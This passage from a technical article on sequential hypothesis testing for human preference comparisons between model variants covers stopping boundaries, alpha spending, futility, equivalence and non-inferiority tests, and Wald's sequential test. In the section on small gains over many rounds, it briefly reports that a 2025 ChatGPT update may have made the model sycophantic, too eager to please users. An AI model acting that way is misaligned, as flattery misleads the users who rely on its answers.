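Pocock's boundary saves the most judgments when B is clearly better. But when the variants are equal, 95% of tests run to the maximum, which is 190 judgments higher for Pocock's boundary than for O'Brien and Fleming's. The better choice therefore depends on how often a team's new variants are real improvements. If every new variant were either equal to the old one or 5 points better, O'Brien and Fleming's boundary would need fewer judgments on average as long as more than about 30% were equal. This is probably the usual situation, because many training changes make little difference. Zhang makes the same argument about clinical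 trials, most of which have failed to show a significant difference.

The boundaries also differ in how strict they are at the last look. Suppose a test with Pocock's boundary reaches its last look at 1,269 judgments, and B has 674 votes. A single test of those votes would give a p-value of about 0.03, but B needs 678 votes, so there is no winner. Zhang calls this embarrassing, and *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, says many clinicians find it difficult to accept. It rarely happens with O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, which requires a p-value of 0.041 at the last look.

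Another argument for high early boundaries is that early data are less reliable. Zhang notes that the first patients in a trial may be unrepresentative. The first votes can be too, since they may come mostly from the fastest raters or from people who are still learning the instructions. A rule that can declare a winner after 254 judgments relies heavily on those votes. But a first boundary of 4.56 is so high that the first look is almost useless for finding a winner.

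Zhang describes a family of boundaries, due to Wang and Tsiatis, in which the z-score needed at look k is c × k^(r − 0.5). Setting r to 0.5 gives Pocock's boundary, and setting it to 0 gives O'Brien and Fleming's. With r = 0.2, a compromise between the two, the z-scores needed at the five looks are 3.42, 2.78, 2.46, 2.25 and 2.11. When B has the planned advantage, the average sample size is lowest at r = 0.45, which is close to Pocock's boundary. The Haybittle-Peto rule is a simpler compromise that requires a p-value below 0.001 at every interim look and below 0.05 at the end. Its overall error rate is slightly above 5%, but a team can apply it without special software.

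Adding more looks soon saves too few judgments to be worthwhile. With O'Brien and Fleming's boundary and a true win rate of 55%, Zhang's figures imply an average of 893 judgments with two looks, 841 with three, 809 with four and 788 with five. The first interim look saves an average of 158 judgments, and the fourth saves 21. Jennison finds the same diminishing returns in designs that have up to 20 looks and can also stop for futility.

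Any saving also depends on the team being able to stop collecting judgments in time. If 100 raters deliver all the judgments in one afternoon, the team will have paid for them before analysing the first batch. To stop early, it would have to pause between batches, and it might prefer to pay for all the judgments and have the answer that day.

### Spending α as the judgments arrive

The classic boundaries assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks, but real studies seldom keep to such a plan. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes how the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial exposed this problem. The trial compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients, and its monitoring board planned seven meetings with O'Brien and Fleming's boundary. At the sixth meeting, the z-score of 2.82 exceeded the boundary of 2.23, and after a long discussion the board stopped the trial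 almost a year early. Critics then pointed out that the board had scheduled its meetings by calendar date, so the number of deaths between meetings varied. It was also unclear which boundary would have applied if the board had called an extra meeting.

Lan and DeMets proposed a more flexible method, called alpha spending, in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (1983). The evaluation team fixes a function α(t) in advance instead of a list of boundaries. The information fraction, t, is the share of the planned maximum information collected so far. For preference votes, that is the number of non-tied judgments so far divided by the planned maximum. The function gives the total chance of a false winner that the team may use up by that point, and it rises from 0 at t = 0 to α at t = 1.

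At the first look, the team sets the boundary so that the chance of crossing it under the null hypothesis is α(t₁). At the second look, the chance of crossing for the first time must be α(t₂) − α(t₁), and later looks follow the same pattern. Each boundary depends only on the current and earlier looks, so the team doesn't need to know how many more looks there will be, or when.

Lan and DeMets give two functions that approximately reproduce the classic boundaries. For a one-sided error rate a, they are:

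O'Brien–Fleming type: a(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t), where z cuts off the top a/2 of the normal distribution

Pocock type: a(t) = a × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The O'Brien–Fleming function is derived by supposing that the team checks after every vote whether B has reached a fixed lead. If the variants are equal, then once B has reached that lead, its lead at any later time is equally likely to be larger or smaller. The chance that B has reached the lead by time t is therefore twice the chance that it is beyond the lead at time t, which is what the formula gives. Pocock's boundary has no equivalent derivation, because with constant checking the result is certain to pass any fixed z-score eventually. Lan and DeMets chose the logarithm because it is simple and gives boundaries similar to Pocock's. For five equally spaced looks, these are 2.44,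 2.43, 2.41, 2.40 and 2.39.

A two-sided test at 5% uses a = 0.025 for each variant and doubles the result. Putting 0.05 into the O'Brien–Fleming formula by mistake gives 0.0056 at t = 0.5, when the correct total is 0.003. The widely used program gsDesign also expects the one-sided rate, so the team should enter 0.025. The program's manual page on RDocumentation omits the factor a from the Pocock-type formula, which would then rise to 1 instead of to the chosen error rate.

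### One unplanned look

Suppose the team plans to collect at most 1,080 judgments with no interim looks, but has chosen a spending function as a precaution. After 540 judgments, a manager asks whether B has already won. The information fraction at that point is 540/1,080, or 0.5.

| Function | α spent by t = 0.5 | z needed now | Votes B needs out of 540 | z needed at the end | Votes B needs out of 1,080 |
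|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming type | 0.003 | 2.96 | 305 | 1.97 | 573 |
| Pocock type | 0.031 | 2.16 | 296 | 2.20 | 577 |

With the O'Brien–Fleming function, the look has almost no effect on the final test. B needs 573 votes at the end, the same number as if the manager had never asked. With the Pocock function, B can win now with nine fewer votes, but the look uses 62% of the permitted error and makes the final test harder to pass.

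### Batches of uneven size

Annotation batches are rarely equal in size. A supplier may deliver 270 judgments in the first week, 378 in the second after hiring more raters, and 432 in the third. With a maximum of 1,080 judgments, the O'Brien–Fleming function gives the following boundaries.

| Judgments so far | t | α spent so far | z needed | B's share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 0.25 | 0.000015 | 4.33 | 63.2% |
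| 648 | 0.60 | 0.0076 | 2.67 | 55.2% |
| 1,080 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.98 | 53.0% |

The team calculates each row only when its batch arrives. If the second batch had contained 200 judgments, the second boundary would have been higher, and the first would have stayed the same. The team measures information by the number of judgments, so after two of the three weeks it has 60% of the information, not the 67% that counting weeks would give.

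Spotify uses alpha spending for experiments on its users because its data usually arrive in daily batches. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* points out that a team that skips a look keeps the unspent α for later. If the team above skipped its second look, the final boundary would fall from 1.98 to 1.96.

DeMets and Lan suggest two looks before half the information is in, to catch major problems or unexpectedly large benefits, then two or three more at equal intervals. With the O'Brien–Fleming function, a very early look can hardly ever produce a winner. As an easy remedy, Lan and DeMets propose capping the boundary at a value such as 3.5. In the five-look design, this would reduce the share B needs after 216 judgments from 65.5% to 61.9%, and the later boundaries would barely change.

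### What breaks the guarantee

Alpha spending lets the team choose when to look, as long as the votes don't influence the choice. Suppose B is just short of the boundary, and the team schedules another look 20 judgments later because a win seems near. The calculation for the new boundary assumes the look would have happened however the votes had gone, but the team added it because they had gone in a way that made a crossing most likely.

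Adding looks after seeing a trend usually does little harm in practice. DeMets and Lan report that with the two standard functions, α barely changes even if the team more than doubles the frequency of looks after seeing a strong trend. They also cite work by Proschan and colleagues showing that, in the worst case, deliberate abuse of a spending function can double the error rate. With the commonly used functions, however, even deliberate abuse raised α no more than could reasonably happen by accident. A team shouldn't discard a result because of an extra look, but it should disclose the look. Tying looks to batch deliveries avoids the problem.

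Changing the spending function after seeing votes is more serious. Suppose the team chose the O'Brien–Fleming function, and the z-score at 540 judgments is 2.5. That is below the boundary of 2.96, but it would have been a win under the Pocock function. If the team switches functions whenever that produces a winner, its error rate rises from 5% to about 6.8%. Readers can't detect the switch from the published result, so the team should record its function before the first vote.

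Collecting past the maximum causes a similar problem. The team has spent all of α by t = 1, so any further test adds to the error. Spotify simulated experiments that collected twice the planned maximum, with 14 to 56 looks, and found false positive rates of 7% to 8% instead of 5%, even with a published correction applied to the later boundaries. A last batch that is merely larger than expected doesn't cause this problem. A team that planned 1,080 judgments and receives 1,130 can make 1,130 its final look and, as Jennison explains, calculate the boundary for the actual number, which keeps the total error at 5%. If the team instead tests at 1,080, finds no winner and tests again at 1,130, the total error rises above 5%.

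Ending an evaluation before its planned maximum size doesn't inflate the false positive rate, but it reduces power. In Spotify's simulation, experiments that ended at two-thirds of the planned size had false positive rates of only 1% to 3%, and their loss of power depended on the spending function. With a function proportional to t², power fell from 90% to about 82%. With t³, which saves more of α for the end, it fell from 93% to about 71%, because the experiments ended before they could spend most of their α. If an evaluation ends early for a reason unrelated to the votes, such as a budget cut, the team can declare its current look the last one and spend all the remaining α there. For example, at 864 of 1,080 judgments, the O'Brien–Fleming function would have spent only 0.024, so the other 0.026 is still available.

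### Raising the maximum after a promising start

A team may also want to raise the maximum sample size if B's lead is smaller than the team had hoped. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the international body that harmonises drug regulation, warns that changing the sample size based on the estimated effect can more than double the error rate if the analysis ignores the change.

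Jennison describes a valid alternative that combines separate z-scores from two stages using weights fixed in advance. Suppose the team plans two stages of 540 judgments. It gives each stage a weight of 0.707, so that the weighted sum has a standard deviation of one when the variants are equal. After the first stage, it decides to double the second to 1,080. The second z-score uses only new votes, so it still has a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, whatever the stage's size. If the plan did not allow stopping after the first stage, the team can compare the weighted sum with 1.96 as usual. However, each vote in the enlarged stage counts only about 71% as much as a vote in the first.

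Statisticians disagree about how useful such adjustments are. Jennison and Bruce Turnbull argued that a team can usually do better by planning for a larger maximum sample size and stopping early when possible, and they calculated that familiar group sequential designs achieve almost all the available savings. Cyrus Mehta and Pocock replied that these results had limited practical value for companies that run trials, because a company may find it easier to get funding for a small trial and ask for more money when the results look promising. For preference evaluations, Jennison and Turnbull's advice seems better. Collecting judgments is cheap compared with enrolling patients, and a team that fears the true win rate is 53% instead of 55% can reserve the larger budget from the start.

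### Judgments that arrive after a stop

Raters often have work in progress when the team decides to stop. Suppose B crosses Pocock's boundary of 2.41 at the second look, with 282 of 508 votes and a z-score of 2.48. Another 60 judgments arrive over the next day and split evenly. B now has 312 of 568 votes, and its z-score has fallen to 2.35, below the boundary.

B has still won by the rule. DeMets and Lan explain that once a result has crossed the boundary, the team can reject the null hypothesis whatever happens later, because the 5% already includes every test that crosses and then falls back. The late votes are still evidence about how much better B is, so discarding them would be wrong. The ICH draft says that sponsors of drug trials should report both the interim analysis and the analysis of all the data, and investigate any difference between them that could affect the assessment of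 the treatment. A model developer can do the same, here by reporting 55.5% at the stop and 54.9% overall. If the late votes had gone 45 to 15 against B, the team would need to check whether they came from different raters or prompts before releasing anything.

A cautious team could require B to pass the boundary again with the late votes included. This can only lower the false positive rate, but it reduces power somewhat. If B has just fallen short at the final look, testing again with 60 late votes extends the test and raises the error rate. The team should therefore wait for all outstanding judgments before it runs the last analysis.

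Sometimes a team continues a test after the results cross the stopping boundary, perhaps because it wants more votes on medical prompts. DeMets and Lan describe a way to recover the α already spent. The team gives up the right to declare a winner from the earlier looks and recalculates the later boundaries as if those looks could never have stopped the test. It then can't claim the early win if the later votes go badly.

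### A trial on 1,000 pairs of models

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied group sequential testing to a public leaderboard of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They drew 1,000 pairs from the top 50 models and compared the two models' scores in each pair on a benchmark of about 14,400 questions from six datasets. Each comparison started with 600 questions and added 100 at a time, using Pocock boundaries calculated with gsDesign, until one model was significantly better or the questions ran out. A comparison could therefore involve nearly 140 looks.

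The method usually saved at least 60% of the questions when the models' scores differed by more than 2 points. When the gap was less than 1.2 points, the comparison typically needed the whole benchmark, and about 24% of pairs never produced a winner. Ling and colleagues likewise conclude that savings from sequential methods depend on difficulty, and that close models may require almost the full benchmark. In a test closer to the choice between A and B, Arviv and colleagues took pairs from the top 15 models and asked whether one beat the other by at least 2 points. Stopping when the answer was clear, or when such an improvement had become unlikely, used 63% of the questions on average.

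They also report that their method separated 76% of the 1,000 pairs, while a fixed sample separated 55%. Much of this difference must come from extra data, because the fixed sample had 1,200 questions and the sequential test could use all 14,400. Arviv and colleagues note that the analysis they used for the fixed sample is more powerful for a given number of questions. A fixed test on the full benchmark should therefore separate at least as many pairs as the sequential test, though it would use more questions. The result still supports the more modest claim that a team unable to predict the gap does better with a large maximum and early stopping than with a small sample chosen by guesswork.

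The savings need a similar correction because they are measured against running the entire benchmark every time. In the running example, where the fixed-size test is already the right size for B's true margin, five looks save 25% to 32% on average.

Arviv and colleagues used benchmark scores, not human judgments. They suggest that their method could also be used to decide when to stop human annotation, but leave the details to future work. A 2-point gap in benchmark scores is not the same as a 2-point preference margin, which would take 6,568 judgments to detect in a fixed-size test at 90% power. Arviv and colleagues also did not correct for testing many pairs, so the 5% error rate applies to each comparison, not to a ranking of all 50 models.

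## Stopping without a winner: futility and equivalence

Group sequential boundaries save very few judgments when A and B are equally good, because they stop a test early only for a clear winner. Rules for stopping without a winner can save many more, but the choice of rule determines what the team may conclude.

### What a test without a winner can show

Suppose the team in the running example is halfway through its fixed-size test, with 526 of its 1,051 judgments. Of these, 51% (about 268) favor B, and a 95% interval for B's win rate runs from 46.7% to 55.3%.

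The interval includes 50%, so there is no significant difference. This is only weak evidence that the models are equally good, because the interval also includes 55%, the true win rate. Researchers often wrongly conclude equivalence from such a result. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because an ordinary test had found no significant difference.

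Futility means that the test is unlikely to find a winner within its planned budget. As *Clinical trials with interim analyses* points out, a futile trial may have had a poor design rather than an ineffective treatment. For example, a preference test with 100 judgments is close to futile from the start if model B's true win rate is 52%, even though B is better.

Equivalence is a positive finding that any difference is smaller than a stated margin. Non-inferiority is a one-sided finding that B is not worse than A by more than a margin. Both require enough data to rule out larger differences.

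### Conditional power

Conditional power is the probability that the test will end with a significant result, given the votes so far and an assumption about the votes to come. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, give this formula for a win by the new treatment:

conditional power = Φ((b + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t))

Here t is the information fraction, b is the current z-score multiplied by √t, and θ is the final z-score the team would expect under its assumption. Φ is the normal distribution function, as before.

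In the example, t is 0.5 and the z-score is 0.46, so b is 0.32. If B's true win rate is 55%, θ is 3.24 and the conditional power is 49%. Counting votes gives nearly the same answer. B needs 558 votes to win and has 268, so it must take 290 of the remaining 525, or 55.2%. A variant with a true win rate of 55% does that almost half the time.

If the team instead assumes B will keep winning 51% of the votes, conditional power is only 3%. The decision to continue or stop can therefore depend on which assumption the team makes.

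Ortega‐Villa and colleagues recommend using the effect the team planned for, because the current trend is very unreliable early in a test. They also describe reverse conditional power, which doesn't require choosing an effect. It is the probability that a test ending in a barely significant win would have had a halfway result this poor or worse. In the example it is 9%, well above their suggested stopping threshold of 2.5%.

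The next table compares three futility rules, each applied once, halfway through the 1,051-judgment test.

| Stop halfway if | B's share must be below | Equal variants stopped | Power if B's win rate is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional power at the planned 55% is under 20% | 49.2% | 36% | 89.9% |
| Reverse conditional power is under 2.5% | 50.0% | 50% | 89.8% |
| Conditional power on the current trend is under 20% | 52.1% | 83% | 85.3% |

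Stopping whenever B is not ahead at halfway barely reduces power, and it saves half the judgments in half of the tests of equal variants. The rule based on the current trend saves more, but it also stops many tests that B would have won. The loss of power grows with each look. Ortega-Villa and colleagues calculate that with six equally spaced looks, the trend rule reduces power from 90% to 69%. If the rule uses the planned effect instead, with the same 20% threshold, power stays at 87.5% or more even if the team checks continuously.

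In the lung cancer trial LUME-Lung 2, the monitoring board recommended stopping enrollment for futility when conditional power on the current trend was 10%. But when researchers later analysed the patients already enrolled, the drug had a significant benefit (p = 0.0435). Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that conditional power under the planned effect had been 62%. Relying on the current trend may not explain the whole reversal, because the interim analysis used assessments of disease progression by investigators, while the final analysis used assessments by central reviewers.

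The planned effect also has a weakness. As Ortega‐Villa and colleagues acknowledge, the data may have made it implausible. If B's win rate were 55%, B would have 268 or fewer votes at the halfway point only about 3% of the time. A team using this rule may keep paying for judgments in the hope of an advantage that its data have made unlikely. This is a reason to consider an equivalence test as well, but it doesn't justify switching to the trend rule.

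Beta spending offers more control over the loss of power. It works like alpha spending, but the team divides the permitted chance of missing a real effect among the looks. Spending it early stops more hopeless tests but requires a larger maximum sample. In Ortega‐Villa and colleagues' example with four looks and 85% power, an aggressive function stops the trial at the first look if the z-score is below 0.28, which can happen even when the new treatment is slightly ahead. A cautious function stops it at that look only if the z-score is −1.06 or lower. The aggressive version needs a maximum sample about 34% larger.

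### Binding and non-binding rules

A futility stop ends the test without declaring a winner, so it can't raise the false positive rate. It can lower that rate, because some of the tests it ends would have gone on to declare a false winner. It also lowers power, because others would have found a real one.

Because stopping for futility prevents some false wins, a team might want to lower the threshold for winning. When the variants are equal, the trend rule in the table reduces the chance of a false win for B from 2.5% to about 2.05%. Lowering B's final threshold from 558 votes to 556 would bring the chance back to 2.5%. This makes the futility rule binding, because continuing past the stopping point with the lower threshold would give B a 3.1% chance of a false win.

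With a non-binding rule, the team keeps the threshold at 558 and may ignore the futility signal without raising the false positive rate. ICH generally recommends non-binding rules because the decision to stop usually depends on more than the main result. In a preference test, the team might want more votes on medical prompts or suspect that a batch of judgments was faulty, and saving two votes isn't worth losing the freedom to continue in such cases.

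The power calculation should still assume that the team will follow the futility rule. Otherwise a team could report 90% power while routinely abandoning tests it would have to finish to reach that figure. *Design Considerations for a Phase II Platform Trial in Major Depressive Disorder* leaves the thresholds for success unchanged but counts every futility stop when calculating power.

### Evidence that the variants are equivalent

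An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the variants differ by at least the equivalence margin, which is the largest difference the team would treat as no difference. The team runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that B is better by at least the margin and one to rule out that it is worse by at least the margin. Each test can use the full 5% error rate because, as *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) explains, B can't be both much better and much worse, so at most one of the two possibilities can be wrongly ruled out.

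The same procedure is easier to apply as an interval. The variants count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for B's win rate lies within the margin. A stricter team can use a 95% interval, which lowers the error rate to 2.5%.

The required number of judgments follows from the width of the interval. Suppose the variants are truly equal and the team wants a 90% chance of showing it. In 90% of tests, B's share falls within 1.645/(2√n) of one half. A 90% interval extends the same distance again on each side of the share, so the two distances together must fit within the margin Δ:

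n = (1.645 + 1.645)² / 4Δ²

For a 95% interval, one of the two numbers becomes 1.96.

| Margin | Judgments, 90% interval | Judgments, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 1,082 | 1,300 |
| ±3 points | 3,006 | 3,610 |
| ±2 points | 6,764 | 8,122 |

Showing equivalence within 2 points takes more than six times as many judgments as showing it within 5. This assumes the models are exactly tied. If B is actually 1 point better, it is only 1 point from the edge of the ±2 margin, so the team needs about 21,400 judgments to show equivalence with a 90% interval.

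If the team checks for equivalence at several looks, it must widen the interval. Otherwise, an unusually even split at one look could hide a real difference. Repeated confidence intervals remain valid together at every look up to a planned maximum. Jennison and Turnbull studied them in a 1989 paper that *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) calls influential. The team can build them by replacing 1.96 with the group sequential boundary for each look. It stops for equivalence when the whole widened interval lies within the margin.

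At the halfway look in the running example, an ordinary 90% interval runs from 47.4% to 54.6%, just inside a margin of ±5 points. With Pocock's boundary of 2.41 for five looks, the interval runs from 45.7% to 56.3%, which extends past the margin, so the team can't stop. If the votes split exactly evenly, the wider interval first fits within ±5 points after about 580 judgments and within ±2 points after about 3,630.

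### Choosing the margin

A wide margin makes equivalence easy to show but nearly meaningless. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, finds no simple rule for setting the margin, but suggests making it consistent with what researchers count as an important improvement. If a team would release B for a 2-point advantage, it can't reasonably treat a 2-point difference as negligible. By that standard, a margin of ±5 points is too wide for many teams, and the narrower margin they need may require more comparisons than they can collect.

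*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) argues that researchers can rarely justify a fixed margin and should instead report the smallest one their data support. If B wins 51% of all 1,051 judgments, the 90% interval ends at 53.5%, so the team can report that B's win rate is within 3.5 points of 50%. Critics object that a margin chosen from the data will always pass its own test. Koobs and Koning reply that the reported limit is still correct with the stated probability, and is more useful for decisions than a pass or fail at a doubtful margin. This is convincing for a report to colleagues who have different standards, but a stopping rule still needs a target so that the team knows when the interval is narrow enough.

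Careless rating also makes equivalence easier to show. Axelsson gives a similar warning about poorly delivered treatments in clinical trials. Suppose B's true win rate is 56%, but a fifth of the raters answer at random. B's expected win rate then falls to 54.8%, which is within 5 points of 50% even though the true rate is not. Careless raters make a winner harder to find, so a team looking for a winner has more reason to check for them than a team hoping to show equivalence.

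### Non-inferiority

Often a team can release B as long as users don't like it noticeably less than A, for example when B answers faster or costs less to run. The test then checks only whether the lower end of the interval is above 50% minus the margin, which is 48% for a margin of 2 points.

With a 95% interval and 90% power, a non-inferiority test needs about 2.63/d² judgments, where d is the distance between B's true win rate and the lower limit. If the variants are equal and the margin is 2 points, d is 0.02 and the test needs 6,568 judgments, as many as it takes to detect a 2-point advantage. The test needs far fewer if B is actually better. At a true win rate of 55%, d is 0.07 and 537 judgments are enough.

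These conclusions can overlap. If B wins 5,100 of 10,000 judgments, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 50.02% to 51.98%. B is then significantly better than A, non-inferior to it, and equivalent within 2 points. These conclusions are compatible because a real difference can be too small to matter.

### Interim tests on translation ratings

*Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) is an early study of interim looks and futility stops on human judgments. It used 4,004 comparisons of machine translation systems that Microsoft had collected over two years. Each comparison had about 1,200 ratings, 600 per system, on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the differences between systems were too small to detect reliably with that many ratings. For translation from English to French, the evaluations could reliably detect differences of about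 3.8 points, but the median difference was 1.2.

Wei and colleagues compared three procedures. The first collected all the ratings and tested once at p < 0.05. The second took three equally spaced looks and declared a winner at any look with p < 0.0221, the threshold under Pocock's correction for three looks. The third added a futility rule that stopped the comparison if p was above 0.5.

Interim testing matched the average power of a fixed test with 1,200 judgments using an average of 990, about 18% fewer. At three times the budget, the reduction was 27% to 28%. Across all pairs, interim testing without a futility rule was only slightly better than the fixed test, so most of the benefit came from stopping unpromising pairs early and using the judgments elsewhere. With the futility rule, a team could plan for up to 2,300 judgments per pair and still use about 1,200 on average.

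Power fell for pairs with small differences and rose for pairs with moderate or large ones. Wei and colleagues accept this trade-off and say that evaluators must be willing to leave some small differences undetected. But average power weights easy and hard pairs equally. A developer who compares close variants of one model has mostly hard pairs and may gain much less.

The rule of stopping at p > 0.5 is also severe at an early look. In the running example, it would stop the test after 350 judgments, a third of the total, if B's share was between 48.2% and 51.8%. This would end half of the tests in which the variants are equal, but also 11% of those in which B's true win rate is 55%.

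Wei and colleagues estimated all these savings by simulation, repeating each procedure 1,000 times on ratings drawn at random, with replacement, from those already collected for each pair. This treats the observed difference between two systems as the true one. Since chance exaggerates some observed differences, the simulation probably makes pairs look easier to separate than they are. Drawing ratings at random also removes any change in them over time. The ratings were scores from 0 to 100, which are not the same as choices between two answers, although the method applies to both.

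No one seems to have replicated this result on newly collected human judgments yet. The closest later test, by Arviv and colleagues, used automatic benchmark scores and found that a 2-point equivalence margin saved many questions when two models were nearly equal.

Wei and colleagues also asked whether better statistics could substitute for more judgments. An automatic quality score can predict part of the variation in human ratings, and subtracting that part makes the average more precise. But the score can't predict disagreement or inconsistency among raters. If a share r of the variance comes from real differences in quality between translations, even a score that predicts those differences perfectly makes each judgment worth only 1/(1 − r) judgments without the score. In crowdworkers' ratings r was 23%, which gives a factor of 1.3. Wei and colleagues conclude that the gain is often only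 about 1.2 times, while many comparisons needed 2 to 10 times as many judgments. Their table lists one exception, a factor of 4.33 for professional ratings of English–German translations, but their formula gives only about 2.1 for that dataset.

*Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) reports larger gains. It used Chatbot Arena votes to estimate how satisfied users would be if the site showed them different mixes of models. Reward models, which predict human preferences, helped to choose which conversations to label. At budgets of 30% to 50% of the data, this took 37% to 48% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same precision, so each label was worth 1.6 to 1.9 random ones. This suggests that the 1.2 figure is not a general limit, but estimating an average over known conversations is a different problem from deciding which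 of two close variants is better.

### Small gains over many rounds

Stopping for futility seems to do more harm when a team improves its model in many small steps. Suppose each of ten training rounds produces a variant that wins 51% of comparisons with the previous one. If the advantages add up in log-odds, as common rating models assume, the tenth variant beats the original about 60% of the time. A fixed-size test needs about 26,300 judgments to detect each 1-point step. A team that tests each change with 1,051 judgments and drops those without a significant win will discard most of the improvement.

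In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) studied this problem at Netflix, where most tested changes have effects near zero. In their simulations, releasing only changes with p < 0.05 could forfeit nearly 80% of the achievable gains. If testing and releasing changes cost nothing, they recommend running many more, smaller tests and using a one-sided threshold closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. This advice depends heavily on those costs. For one Netflix program, the 0.05 threshold was optimal when releasing a change took several engineers roughly a year.

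They object to discarding every change that lacks a significant win, not to stopping early. After a futility stop, a team that can switch for free may still release whichever variant has more votes, as in Manski's approach of limiting expected loss.

Small losses can also add up. Axelsson describes "biocreep", in which each new treatment is non-inferior to the last but the newest is much worse than the first. If each of ten successive variants wins 48% of comparisons with its predecessor, a 2-point loss that is within a typical non-inferiority margin, the last wins only about 31% of comparisons with the original. Changes can also interact. OpenAI reported that several changes in an April 2025 update to ChatGPT had looked beneficial individually but may together have made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please its users.

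A better response to both problems is to compare the latest variant with an older one at regular intervals. After ten 1-point gains, 263 judgments give a 90% chance of detecting that the tenth variant beats the original, while testing all ten steps separately would take about 263,000 in total. The comparison can't identify which rounds helped, but it can detect a long decline that every individual test missed.

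## Tests that stay valid at every look

Alpha spending lets a team choose its looks as it goes, but the team must still fix a maximum number of judgments and stop testing at that number. An anytime-valid test has no such limit. Its error guarantee holds at all sample sizes at once, so the team can check after every vote, stop for any reason, or buy more judgments after an inconclusive result. These tests build on one that the statistician Abraham Wald published three decades before Pocock's boundary.

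### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test for choosing between two exact hypotheses. In the running example, the hypotheses are that B's win rate is 50% and that it is 55%. After each vote, the team updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the votes so far if B's win rate is 55%, divided by their probability if it is 50%. A vote for B multiplies the ratio by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and a vote for A multiplies it by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9.

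The test has two thresholds, where β is the permitted chance of missing B's advantage:

B wins if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α

The test ends without a winner if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α)

This version can declare only B the winner, so α is 2.5%, half of the usual two-sided 5%. With 90% power, β is 10% and the thresholds are 36 and 0.103. A team that also wants to be able to declare A the winner can run a second test with the roles reversed.

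Under this rule, B wins when its lead reaches n/20 + 36 votes, where n is the number of judgments collected. The test ends without a winner when the lead drops to n/20 − 23. After 500 judgments, for example, B wins if its lead is 61 or more, and the test ends without a winner if its lead is 2 or less.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, which makes the average length easy to calculate. If B's win rate is 55%, each vote changes the log of the ratio by an average of 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9, or about 0.0050. The log ends near ln 36 = 3.58 in 90% of tests and near ln 0.103 = −2.28 in the other 10%, for an average of 3.00. Dividing 3.00 by 0.0050 gives an average length of about 598 votes.

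| B's true win rate | Average judgments | Chance that B wins | Chance of needing more than 1,051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 424 | 2.5% | 6% |
| 52.5% | about 810 | 39% | 27% |
| 55% | 598 | 90% | 12% |
| 60% | 238 | 99.9% | almost none |

These averages are up to 4% too low, because the last vote usually pushes the ratio slightly past the threshold. They are still far below the 1,051 judgments the fixed-size test needs. In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer judgments on average than this sequential test, whether B's win rate is 50% or 55%.

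The proof covers only those two win rates. At 52.5%, the votes fit both hypotheses about equally well, so the ratio moves up and down at random, with no trend, until it happens to cross a threshold. The test also has no maximum length, and about 6% of tests at that win rate run past 2,100 judgments, twice the fixed size. A team with a limited budget has to set a cap, which will stop some tests that would have found a winner.

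As with a futility stop, ending at the lower threshold doesn't show that the variants are equivalent, because B fails to win the test 61% of the time when its true win rate is 52.5%.

Developers of the open-source chess program Stockfish use a version of Wald's test to decide whether to accept a change. Their testing system, Fishtest, plays the changed program against the current one until the likelihood ratio reaches a threshold. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the system replaces unknown quantities in the hypotheses with the values that best fit the games so far. This makes the error rates approximate.

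The number of games a test takes varies widely. One change, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026), passed after 89,472 games. The test of another, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0458* (2026), took 262,880 games with the same thresholds, which correspond to 5% error rates in both directions. In the longer test, the changed program won 50.2% of the games that were not draws. Few teams could collect that many human judgments, but such variation would also be awkward for a team that has to book raters in advance.

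Fishtest also saves games by scoring them in pairs. The two programs normally play each opening twice, swapping colours, so an opening that favours White helps each program once. In the 89,472-game test, the variance of a pair's total score was about half what it would be for two unrelated games, so scoring by pairs needs about half as many games.

### Evidence as a gambler's capital

Suppose the team drops the lower threshold and stops only when B wins. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) points out that such a test always finds a real difference eventually if the team keeps collecting observations, but the team can't predict how many it will need. The benefit is that the team no longer has to plan when to stop.

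A gambling analogy explains why the error rate stays under control. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) describes testing as a game in which a gambler starts with capital of 1 and bets repeatedly against the null hypothesis. For preference votes, the gambler stakes a share λ of the current capital on B before each vote. A vote for B multiplies the capital by 1 + λ, and a vote for A multiplies it by 1 − λ.

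If raters prefer neither variant, the average multiplier is

½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1

so the game is fair, and the gambler's expected capital stays at 1 however many votes arrive. The size of the stake may change from vote to vote and may depend on earlier votes. It must not depend on the vote that the gambler is betting on.

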